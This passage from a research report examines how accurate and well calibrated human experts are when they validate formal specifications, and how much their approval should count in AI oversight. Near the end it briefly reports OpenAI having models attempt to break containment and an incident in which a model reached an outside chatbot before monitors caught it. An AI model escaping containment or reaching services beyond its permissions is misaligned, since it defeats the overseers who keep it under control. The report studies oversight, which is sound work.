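Nearly half of the experts chose one of two "definite" answers that contradict each other. At least 21 of the 130 experts would have been certain and wrong if the question had a single right answer, but it probably meant different things to different people. Some experts complained that the survey did not define "trustworthy", and others would not call a system trustworthy without an objective justification, which makes formal methods necessary almost by definition. Garavel and colleagues also point out that "probably" for simple systems and "probably not" for complex ones can express the same opinion.

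The survey cannot measure calibration because it collected opinions about the field, with no outcomes to compare them with. The answers were also anonymous, and Garavel and colleagues did not link one person's answers across questions, so nobody could use them to check the same experts' judgments later.

Islam, Islam and colleagues came closer to asking about validation in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (September 2026). They surveyed 16 people who use software to prove that security protocols are safe, 13 of whom rated their own expertise as advanced or deep. When asked how confident they were that their formal models accurately reflected the real protocols, three participants chose "slightly confident", three "moderately confident", seven "confident" and three "very confident", for an average of about 3.6 out of 5.

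These experts expressed some doubt and gave good reasons for it, unlike the 13 experts in capture the flag, who were highly confident on a task where most people did badly. Half said they had no systematic way to validate a model against the real protocol, and seven said they could not cross-check it against the actual software. Perhaps experts are more cautious about work they know well. Another possible explanation is that the researchers sent about 100 invitations to a survey about problems with these tools, and the people who replied may have been unusually aware of those problems.

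Islam and colleagues did not check whether any of the models were accurate, so the average rating of 3.6 could be too high, too low or about right. Each person also gave only one rating for their models in general, so resolution can't be measured.

These experts get feedback about only one kind of mistake. If a model allows an attack that could not really happen, the software may display the attack, and the expert can look into it. Of the 12 people who had used Tamarin, one of the main tools, 10 said they dealt with such false alarms by analyzing the attack by hand, and 8 said they corrected the model or specification. If a model leaves out something that makes a real attack possible, the software reports that the protocol is safe. Years of practice could therefore teach experts to recognize models that are too pessimistic but not models that miss real attacks.

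### What field failures can show

Most of the faults in HACL*, libcrux and the three systems Fonseca studied were in unverified code, and the proofs largely guaranteed what their developers said they would. Experts therefore have good reason to be very confident that a program meets its specification once a tool has actually checked the proof. The record gives them no comparable reason to be confident in the specification or in the assumptions that connect it to the world.

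Specification faults can stay hidden for years, so the small number found so far does not show that specifications are usually right. Neither of the specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found had made the existing servers misbehave, whereas most of the shim-layer bugs could crash or hang a server.

It is also hard to judge calibration from the number of faults without knowing the number of successes. HACL*'s developers found two specification bugs in nine years, but Bhargavan does not report how many specifications they wrote or how sure they were of each. Suppose they wrote 40. If they had been 95% sure of each one, they should have expected two faults. If they had been 99% sure, they should have expected 0.4, and the chance of two or more would have been only about 6%. The same two bugs could therefore come from well-calibrated or overconfident experts, and any undiscovered faults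 would mean that their confidence was less justified.

Measuring calibration in the field would require developers to write down a probability for each specification before release. Someone else would then have to examine all the specifications, or a random sample, not just the ones that had caused trouble.

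## Tests of ways to improve reviewers' accuracy and calibration

Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers more accurate or their confidence more useful, but almost never on formal-methods experts. The exception appears to be Hurley and colleagues' route-drawing experiment, which included only seven such experts and found no significant benefit. The other tests involved students, programmers, teachers and bookkeepers, so they only suggest what might help formal-methods experts.

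### Choosing between behaviors

Someone deciding whether a specification is valid must first find a bad run and then recognize that it is bad. Software can do the first step. Suppose an engineer has two versions of the robot's specification, one that requires a safe distance until step 20 and one until step 30. A tool can look for a run that only the first version allows, such as the straight route, and show it to a reviewer, who judges whether it is acceptable. A reviewer who would miss the 20 in the formula can still see that the robot is right beside an opponent at step 22.

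Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, describe a procedure of this kind for linear temporal logic, which they call Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout (PICK):

1. The user describes the behavior in English, and a language model writes candidate formulas.
2. The software adds altered formulas that contain common misunderstandings of the logic.
3. It takes two candidates and finds traces that one allows and the other forbids.
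4. The user classifies each trace as acceptable or unacceptable.
5. The software discards candidates that conflict with the user's answers and compares the rest in the same way. If one candidate survives, the software returns it. If none does, it reports a problem.

For example, an engineer who wants a red light to be on in exactly one state might get these three candidates:

- F(red ∧ X(G(¬red)))
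- red ∧ F(G(¬red))
- (¬red) U (red ∧ X(G(¬red)))

Only the third formula is right. The first is the one that some researchers wrote by mistake in both surveys of temporal logic. A run in which the light is on, off, on and then off forever satisfies the first two formulas but not the third. A user who rejects this run gives evidence against both wrong formulas without having to read any of the three.

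Prasad and colleagues tried the procedure on people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic. The candidate formulas were answers that people had given in the team's earlier studies of misconceptions. People classified a median of 13 traces with nine candidates, 10 with seven, and 8 with three. If one conflicting classification were enough to discard a candidate, three candidates would never need more than three classifications. The procedure apparently requires more evidence, which should protect the right formula from a single careless classification.

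These figures show that novices can finish the task with a manageable amount of work, but they don't measure how often people ended up with the right formula or how sure they were of it. They are therefore not evidence of better accuracy or calibration. The procedure is also limited to the candidates it has. If every version of the robot's specification contained the 20, no comparison would depend on that number, and the user might never see the bad route. Adding candidates based on common misunderstandings makes this less likely, but only for mistakes that researchers already know about.

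### Choosing between tests

Better evidence supports a similar procedure for ordinary programs. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which asks the user about tests instead of traces. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It asks about the test that divides the programs most evenly, because either answer eliminates about half of them. For example, if the user wants a function that recognizes two lowercase words joined by an underscore, TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user answers "no", TiCoder removes every program that accepts it.

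Fifteen programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, tried three assistants on three tasks. Each task started with five programs, only one of which was correct. One assistant showed all five. Another first asked the programmer whether each of two tests should pass, and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third asked the programmer to supply the expected output of each test.

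| | All five programs shown | Pass-or-fail questions | Programmer supplies output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Average mental workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The pass-or-fail questions raised accuracy from 40% to 84% (p = 0.001). Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to choose from, since people who answered the questions correctly had only three or four left. But that raises the chance of a lucky guess only from one in five to at most one in three, which is too little to explain the whole gain.

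Confidence did not change significantly. The gap between confidence and accuracy probably narrowed, because accuracy rose so much, but ratings on a 20-point scale are not probabilities and can't be compared directly with accuracy. People were right less often when they supplied outputs than when they answered pass-or-fail questions, yet they were just as confident. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy improved, but not whether people became better at recognizing their own mistakes.

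The procedure depends heavily on the user's answers. One task asked for the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer said 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder remove every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions. They also warn that people might have accepted 3 if the software had proposed it, though participants rejected a proposed test with a wrong answer on another task.

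TiCoder may have worked better than drawing routes because the software chose the examples. It looks for an input on which the candidates give different outputs, so the person is more likely to see the case that matters.

### Altering correct outputs

If some correct answers are already available, software can test a specification without asking anyone to judge a new behavior. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) starts with an input and its correct output and checks that the specification accepts them. The software then changes the output in several ways and scores the specification's completeness by the share of wrong versions it rejects.

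For example, the weak specification for finding the elements that two lists share was tested on [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]. It accepted the right answer, [4, 5], but it also accepted [4] and [5] alone. Its completeness score was only 0.6.

Two researchers gave the specification its "strong" label when they reviewed specifications by hand for *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024). Lahiri's software could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and it found at least two more that were labeled "strong" but too weak. One was for a function that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for the list 3, 5, 7 it would accept 1,000, when the correct answer is 4.

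In a March 2026 paper on intent formalization, Lahiri counts five faults that human labelling had missed: three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistencies caused by copying errors. According to the 2024 study, however, the copying errors were in the tests, where someone had, for example, entered 25 instead of 125 as the cube of 5. The method therefore found three specifications that reviewers had wrongly called strong, along with some mistakes in the tests.

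A larger check of the same collection used proofs instead of a few altered outputs. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it and give different outputs for the same input. Their software tries to find such a pair or prove that only one output is possible. Its results contradicted 20 of 218 hand-assigned labels. In 19 of the 20, the researchers had labelled a specification "strong" and the software showed it was weak.

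This looks like the same lean towards approval, now in researchers who study formal verification. But "strong" was by far the more common label, at least in one batch, where it applied to 103 of 114 specifications, so most mistakes would probably be wrong "strong" labels even without a bias. The definition of "strong" is also strict. A specification that lets a program list shared elements in any order counts as weak, even if the user does not care about the order, so some of the 19 labels may have been reasonable.

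*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) applies the altered-output method to Java and also tests which inputs a specification permits. In one example, a function should turn lowercase letters into capitals and capitals into lowercase. The program passed verification, but its AI-written specification required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so it would allow "a" to become "Q". The specification also wrongly excluded inputs such as "+", which the function should leave unchanged.

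Two PhD students with seven years of Java experience each rated 100 verified specifications without seeing these scores, then settled their disagreements by discussion. In 67 cases, Spec-Harness's combined score for outputs matched their verdict on whether the specification was adequate. This agreement is modest, since a coin flip would match about 50. Most of the mismatches involved specifications that excluded valid inputs, a fault that Spec-Harness scores separately. The students' verdicts may also have been wrong in some cases, so the 67% agreement rate does not measure the score's accuracy.

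These tools can make a review more accurate by finding faults that people have missed. They are also useful beyond small exercises, as Silva and colleagues note that the IronSpec method uncovered ten specification bugs in six verified systems. None of these studies tested whether reviewers become more accurate or better calibrated when they see the results. A good score could make reviewers overconfident, because it covers only the inputs and outputs that the software tested. To use these tools for a robot, someone would have to supply some acceptable runs and confirm that the altered ones were unacceptable.

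### Showing what the machine verified

A reviewer can also be wrong about what a tool has verified. *LeanSide* lets students check this by showing them the formal version of each proof step in ordinary mathematical language. This checking raised their confidence, and other results from the study help show whether the increase was justified.

Experts who knew the course material judged whether the formal version of each step was faithful to what the student had written. They found it unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The rate was much higher for incorrect steps because the software sometimes repaired a small mistake, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product, to get Lean to accept the statement. The student could then see a wrong step marked as verified.

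The 23 students, none of whom could write a Lean proof unaided, were good at noticing such changes. *LeanSide* reports that they agreed with the experts on 87% of faithful translations and 83% of unfaithful ones. These rates allow a rough estimate of how much the checking helped:

1. Before any checking, 40 of 1,155 translations were unfaithful, or 3.5%.
2. Students would accept about 970 of the 1,115 faithful translations (87%).
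3. They would also accept about 7 of the 40 unfaithful ones (17%).
4. Among the translations they accepted, about 7 in 977 would be unfaithful, or 0.7%.

Checking therefore removed about four-fifths of the risk of relying on a bad translation. The experts found only one case in which the software faithfully translated an incorrect step and still marked it as correct. The students' extra confidence in steps they had checked was probably justified, though these results do not measure their calibration.

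The main weakness was where students directed their attention. They looked first at steps with error messages and sometimes overlooked a green mark beside a step that the software had changed. LeanSide requires them to confirm the meaning of every step before they submit a proof, but they usually left this until the end. Even a faithfully translated step can be true for a reason the student did not have in mind. One student discovered from comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled 0.

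LeanSide's students had an easier task than the people in capture the flag or the programmers who judged postconditions, whom plain-English versions did not significantly help. The students checked each translation against a sentence they had just written, while the others had to work out everything a whole specification allowed. Showing what a tool verified may therefore help the person who wrote a requirement more than an outside reviewer.

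### Planting errors

Reviewers can't learn from mistakes that nobody finds, but an organization can plant known ones. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with 12 experts who had teaching experience. The experts watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own. Without telling the experts, the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were at least two points off on a five-point scale.

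The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where catching an error meant rating their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave equally low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores. If any higher rating counts as approval, they approved 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the planted errors. This gives a d′ of about 1.13, which indicates some ability to tell good scores from bad ones, and a c of about −0.72, which indicates a strong lean towards approval.

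Dong and colleagues emphasize that noticing an error seldom led experts to change their own scores. The experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores. Keeping their original score was often the right response to an AI score they distrusted.

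The result depends on which errors the researchers chose. Experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The researchers had also dropped eight of their original 34 planted errors because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. This probably removed some of the hardest errors. One researcher decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments.

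Planting errors in this way measured the experts' accuracy but did not improve it, because the experts received no feedback. Researchers could also plant errors in specifications, for example by changing a 30 to a 20 or deleting a clause, and ask reviewers how likely each of their verdicts is to be correct. Telling reviewers the answers afterwards would give them the quick feedback that validation usually lacks. Forecasters became less overconfident after a short course, but nobody appears to have tried anything similar with people who validate specifications.

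Measuring one reviewer would also take many planted faults. If a reviewer caught 44% of 26 faults, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, too large to distinguish that person reliably from someone who catches 55%. The faults would have to resemble the ones engineers make, because a reviewer could become good at spotting altered numbers and still miss a requirement that nobody had thought to write down.

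### Ranking reviewers by their records

Instead of trying to improve its reviewers, an organization could rely more on those with the best judgment. Sinha and Pandey (2026) argue in *Knowing What You Know* that the best way to rank reviewers is by calibration. They studied 483 bookkeepers who used an accounting platform run by the software company Docyt. An AI system categorized each financial transaction, and a bookkeeper either confirmed or corrected its choice. Over six months, the bookkeepers made 541,621 decisions and confirmed the AI's choice 71% of the time.

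Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as successful if no other reviewer later overturned it. They also gave each bookkeeper a behavioral score for each client, based on how long decisions took, how rarely the bookkeeper reversed them, and how consistent the pattern of decisions was. They expected this score to confuse experts with overconfident people, and it did. Among bookkeepers who seldom changed their own decisions, they compared two groups:

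| | Experts | "Overconfident" |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper–client pairs | 1,211 | 577 |
| Average behavioral score | 70.1 | 76.2 |
| Corrections that survived | 99.2% | 5.2% |

A manager who took decisiveness as a sign of skill would have preferred the wrong group. But the contrast between 99.2% and 5.2% is less impressive than it looks, because Sinha and Pandey formed the groups by survival rate, with a cutoff of 85%. Because about 98% of corrections across the platform survived, the second group can have made only a small share of all corrections, and many of its members' survival rates may rest on just a few.

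The study also did not measure calibration as psychologists define it, because it did not ask the bookkeepers how sure they were. People can decide quickly because they are bored or short of time rather than confident. Survival is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since a wrong correction survives if nobody looks at it again or if the next reviewer makes the same mistake. This problem would be worse when validating specifications, because far fewer people check each decision.

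Survival was nearly the same for new and experienced bookkeepers, between 98.5% and 99.4%. Sinha and Pandey conclude that calibration is a stable trait that people do not learn on the job. But rates that start so close to 100% leave little room for improvement, so they are weak evidence about whether people can learn it.

The evidence for using better confidence estimates is stronger for the AI's confidence than for reviewers' confidence. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm each of the AI's choices, and tested it on past records. If bookkeepers had reviewed only the 20% of transactions where this model rated the AI's choice least likely to be right, they would have missed 29.1% of the needed corrections. If they had reviewed the 20% where the AI itself was least confident, they would have missed 36.3%. Sinha and Pandey have designed a randomized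 trial of assigning work by calibration but have not yet reported results.

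## How much an expert's approval should count in AI oversight

A company that cannot improve its reviewers can work out how much to rely on them. Suppose it thinks a robot's specification is probably valid, and an expert then approves the specification. How much more confident the company should become depends on how often the expert approves valid specifications and how often they approve invalid ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two rates with the company's starting estimate.

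### What an approval is worth

The rule is simplest in odds. An 80% chance that a specification is valid means odds of 4 to 1. As before, let H be the share of valid specifications that the reviewer approves and F the share of invalid ones. Then:

odds after approval = odds before × H/F

Here are two invented reviewers, both starting from 80%.

| | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves valid specifications (H) | 70% | 95% |
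| Approves invalid specifications (F) | 60% | 20% |
| H/F | 1.17 | 4.75 |
| Odds after approval | 4.67 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Chance of validity after approval | 82% | 95% |
| Chance of validity after rejection | 75% | 20% |

The weak reviewer's approval adds only about two percentage points to the probability that a specification is valid, because this reviewer is nearly as likely to approve an invalid specification as a valid one. In a batch of 100 specifications, 20 of them invalid, the weak reviewer would approve 12 of the invalid ones and the strong reviewer would approve 4.

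Whether an approval justifies release also depends on how much harm an invalid specification would do. If releasing an invalid specification does 10 times as much harm as releasing a valid one does good, release is worthwhile only when the odds that the specification is valid are better than 10 to 1. The strong reviewer's approval is therefore enough when the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. The weak reviewer's approval raises the limit only to 4.67 times, from 4 times with no review. Neither approval is enough when the harm could be 1,000 times the benefit.

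How much an approval should count depends on the reviewer's strictness as well as ability. The lenient and strict reviewers at the start of the report were equally good at telling valid specifications from invalid ones, but the lenient one approved 90% of valid specifications and 60% of invalid ones, while the strict one approved 40% and 10%. If a specification has the same 80% chance of being valid before review, the lenient reviewer's approval raises that chance to 86% and the strict reviewer's raises it to 94%. However, the strict reviewer also rejects 48 of the 80 valid specifications in every 100.

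The same calculation works for real reviewers whose rates of accepting correct and incorrect work are known. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted 74% of correct postconditions and 51% of incorrect ones, so their approval would raise an 80% chance of correctness to 85%. Approval from the teaching experts who checked an AI system's scores would raise it to 87%, and approval from the students who compared a formal translation with a sentence they had just written would raise it to 95%. These students had the least expertise of the three groups and the easiest task, so a good record on one task is weak evidence of how much the same person's approval should count on another.

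Nobody appears to have published both rates for formal-methods experts who validate specifications, so a company that relies on their approval is guessing at H/F.

### Confidence and second opinions

A reviewer's confidence can improve the estimate only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose the weak reviewer is "very confident" in 80% of correct approvals and 80% of mistaken ones. Hearing "very confident" then multiplies the odds of validity by 80/80, or 1, so the chance of validity stays at 82%.

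If experts said "very confident" for 60% of their correct approvals and 20% of their mistaken ones, hearing it would triple the odds that a specification was correct, raising the chance to 93%. For approvals without it, the chance would be 70%, and the company could send those specifications back for another look. The faculty doctors in Friedman's experiment came fairly close to this pattern, but the programmers who judged postconditions did not, and capture the flag included too few experts to give a useful figure.

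Taking stated confidence literally can be worse than ignoring it. If the weak reviewer says "99% sure" with every approval, a company that believes the figure will expect one invalid specification in every 100 approved and get about 18. A company that knew the reviewer's record could read "99%" as "82%".

Asking a second expert is an obvious remedy. If two strong reviewers make mistakes independently, the second approval multiplies the odds of validity by 4.75 again and raises the chance from 95% to 98.9%.

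But reviewers with the same training may not make independent mistakes. Experienced users of both temporal logic and Z sometimes made the same mistakes as one another. Suppose that three-quarters of the invalid specifications that fool the first reviewer would fool anyone with the same training, and that the second reviewer approves the usual 20% of the rest. The second reviewer will then approve 80% of the invalid specifications that reach them. If they still approve 95% of the valid ones, their approval raises the chance that a specification is valid only from 95% to 95.8%. More reviewers with the same training could not raise it above about 96.2%, even if they never rejected a valid specification.

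A less accurate reviewer who makes different mistakes can be more useful. If this reviewer approves 80% of valid specifications and 40% of invalid ones, independently of the first reviewer, their approval would raise the chance that a specification is valid from 95% to 97.4%. This supports pairing a formal-methods expert with an auditor or a person who has operated the robots.

Software can also miss the same faults as a reviewer. Suppose a batch of 100 specifications contains 20 invalid ones. Fifteen have obvious faults, which a strong reviewer always catches, and five have subtle faults, of which the reviewer catches one. If a tool removes the 15 obvious cases first, 94% of the remaining specifications are valid before review. The reviewer's approval then raises the figure to 95%, the same as without the tool. The reviewer's record from before the tool was introduced would therefore greatly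 overstate what approval now adds, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

Repeated attempts also make an approval less informative. If a developer keeps resubmitting an invalid specification with cosmetic changes, and each time a fresh reviewer has an independent 20% chance of approving it, the chance of at least one approval in five tries is 67%. Nearly every valid specification would also pass within five tries, so an approval would raise the probability that a specification is valid from 80% to only about 86%. This matters more now that AI systems can write new versions in minutes. A company would need to record the rejections along with the final approval.

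### The case for relying on experts

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to use expert judgment where it is most needed. They think tests alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers can always miss something. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The researchers draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

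The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a delivery robot, the world model might describe how the robot, cars and pedestrians can move. The specification might limit the chance of a collision, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot stays within that limit. Nobody would need to understand the robot's neural network. A machine can check the proof, so experts can spend their time on the specification and the world model. Together, these should be much smaller than a record of everything the robot might do.

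The guarantee still depends partly on expert approval. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that captures everything people want in every situation). At level 5, AI writes the specification in parts and people audit each part. Their similar scale for world models includes a level at which experts in the subject fully audit the model.

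The verifier has become much more practical since 2024. The paper described proofs as often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs and predicted that AI would make them easier. AI has since done this for software, as Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries show. Proofs about a robot among pedestrians are harder. Still, as proofs become easier to produce, the argument for moving experts from checking proofs to checking specifications gets stronger. Mistakes in the specification also make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

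The size of that risk also depends on the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved to meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 97% over 30 steps but only 37% over 1,000. If the company is also 95% sure that the specification is valid, and the two kinds of error are independent, it can be about 92% sure that the robot will do what people want over 30 steps. A perfect proof does not raise that figure, because the remaining doubt comes from people's judgments of the specification and the world model.

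### Doubts about specifying safety

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why some specifications are hard to write. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read such beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

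They propose starting with narrower requirements. A self-driving car can have rules about lawful driving and collisions, and an automated medical laboratory can have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. Developers can also use easier substitutes for a concept such as harm, or several specifications at once when they are unsure which is right. These approaches are sensible, but an expert still has to judge whether a substitute matches what people care about and whether the requirements leave anything out. A car can obey every listed rule and still do something dangerous that no rule covers.

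Some specifications would also contain parts that no expert can check by reading. At level 4 of the scale, the specification is a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognize human concepts. For example, a formula might require a distance of two metres from every pedestrian and rely on a network to identify the pedestrians. An expert could be right to approve the formula and still miss that the network fails to detect people in wheelchairs.

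Another objection is that the world is too complicated for any accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of human behavior without predicting what each person will do. They add that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

Writing assumptions down helps, since a reviewer can't question an assumption that nobody has stated. But reviewers also have to notice when a stated assumption is wrong, and the experiments give reason to doubt that they will. Participants in capture the flag did badly even though the specifications were short. A short specification takes less time to read, but its consequences aren't necessarily easier to see.

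Splitting a large specification into small parts has a similar limit. If experts audit 50 parts and each audit has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 61%, assuming independent errors. Separate audits would also miss faults that arise from interactions between individually reasonable parts.

### When oversight gives false assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues want experts to check a system before it acts. Many governments instead require people to supervise algorithms in use. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines about 40 such policies. Green finds evidence that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also finds that the policies legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can adopt one by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and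 the vendor can blame that person.

A reviewer's sign-off can make matters worse than having none. Suppose a company is 80% sure that a robot's specification is valid, and will release the robot only if it is at least 90% sure. The weak reviewer approves the specification, and the company mistakenly treats this as approval from the strong reviewer. Using Bayes' rule, it raises its confidence to 95% and releases the robot, although the correct figure is 82%. Across 100 such specifications, the company would release 68 robots, 12 of them with invalid specifications, whereas without the reviewer it would have released none.

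The company would also have lost the benefit of the 56 valid ones, so whether the review did more harm than good depends on the stakes. But the company set the 90% rule because it considered anything less too risky, and the sign-off led it to break that rule without noticing.

Green was writing about governments, but he has given companies the same warning. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) describes an op-ed in which he and a co-author urge governments and companies to face the limits of human oversight before offering it as a remedy.

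Supporters of expert review can reply that validating a specification differs from supervising an algorithm. A formal-methods expert can spend days on one specification before release, run a model checker and ask for changes. An official who sees an algorithm's recommendations on case after case has fewer options. Without the expert, somebody would still have to judge which specification to use, and that person might know less.

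This reply is plausible, but it needs evidence about how well experts do with their usual tools, and the Lincoln Laboratory experiments tested them without those tools. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could then review and approve the decision. The same rule would suit a company that relies on formal-methods experts. The company could keep its experts, but it would have to find out how reliable their approvals are before using those approvals to justify a release.

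### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

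Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in that work (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

Neither article requires anyone to measure how accurate or well calibrated the overseers are. An organization could cite a qualification or a course, but these do not show how often a person approves a bad output. Knowing about a bias may not correct it, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's probability experts knew about overconfidence and overcorrected for it.

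Article 14 comes closest to addressing shared errors in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This should stop one person from copying the other, but both may be misled by the same resemblance in the same blurred image. The article does not require them to have different training or evidence. It also allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats two checks as disproportionate.

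These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Even then, the two articles will cover only part of the problem. Article 14 is about supervising a system in use, while a formal-methods expert usually approves a specification before anyone uses the system. A provider could meet the duty to make its robot easy to stop even if it had built the robot to an invalid specification.

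### How OpenAI reviews its models

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, presented them as one way for developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

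Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses safety cases and reviews. A model passes through three stages: research, staff use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to each new stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

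Reviewing a safety case is much like reviewing a specification. All the evidence can be accurate while the argument omits how the model will actually fail. Reviewers could also approve a persuasive document whether or not the model is safe, which would leave H/F close to 1.

OpenAI tests some of its other safeguards in detail. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their containment, and it has measured that a halt order stops a model's output within 35 seconds. According to 日本時事新聞, it has also reported how people responded to a real incident on September 20. Its monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached an outside chatbot, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. The site's long account of the policy describes no similar test of the people who approve safety cases. OpenAI may run such tests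 privately, but the published rules do not appear to require them.

How often a reviewer refuses provides a little evidence about how much its approval should count. A committee that approved everything would have an H and an F of 100%, so its approval would carry no information. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had asked for more data on many other occasions. These requests show that approval is not automatic, but not whether the delayed models were more dangerous than the ones the committee let through, which H/F depends on.

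Experts' authority matters too, because a correct objection protects nobody if others can ignore it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations that the company's leaders could approve or reject. Approval from such a group is evidence for the decision-makers, and its value depends on whether they act on the group's objections as readily as on its approval.

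In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which should reduce the pressure to approve. But reviewers with no financial stake can still make the same mistakes as the company's staff if they use the same tests and assumptions. Comparing the faults each group misses would show how independent their errors are.

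Planting known faults in the material under review would provide the missing rates, and even a small test could be useful. Suppose a reviewer approves 5 of 25 planted invalid cases and is known to approve 95% of valid ones. If a case initially has an 80% chance of being valid, this reviewer's approval would raise that to between about 91% and 99%. The range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish this reviewer from the weak one, whose approval gives only 82%.
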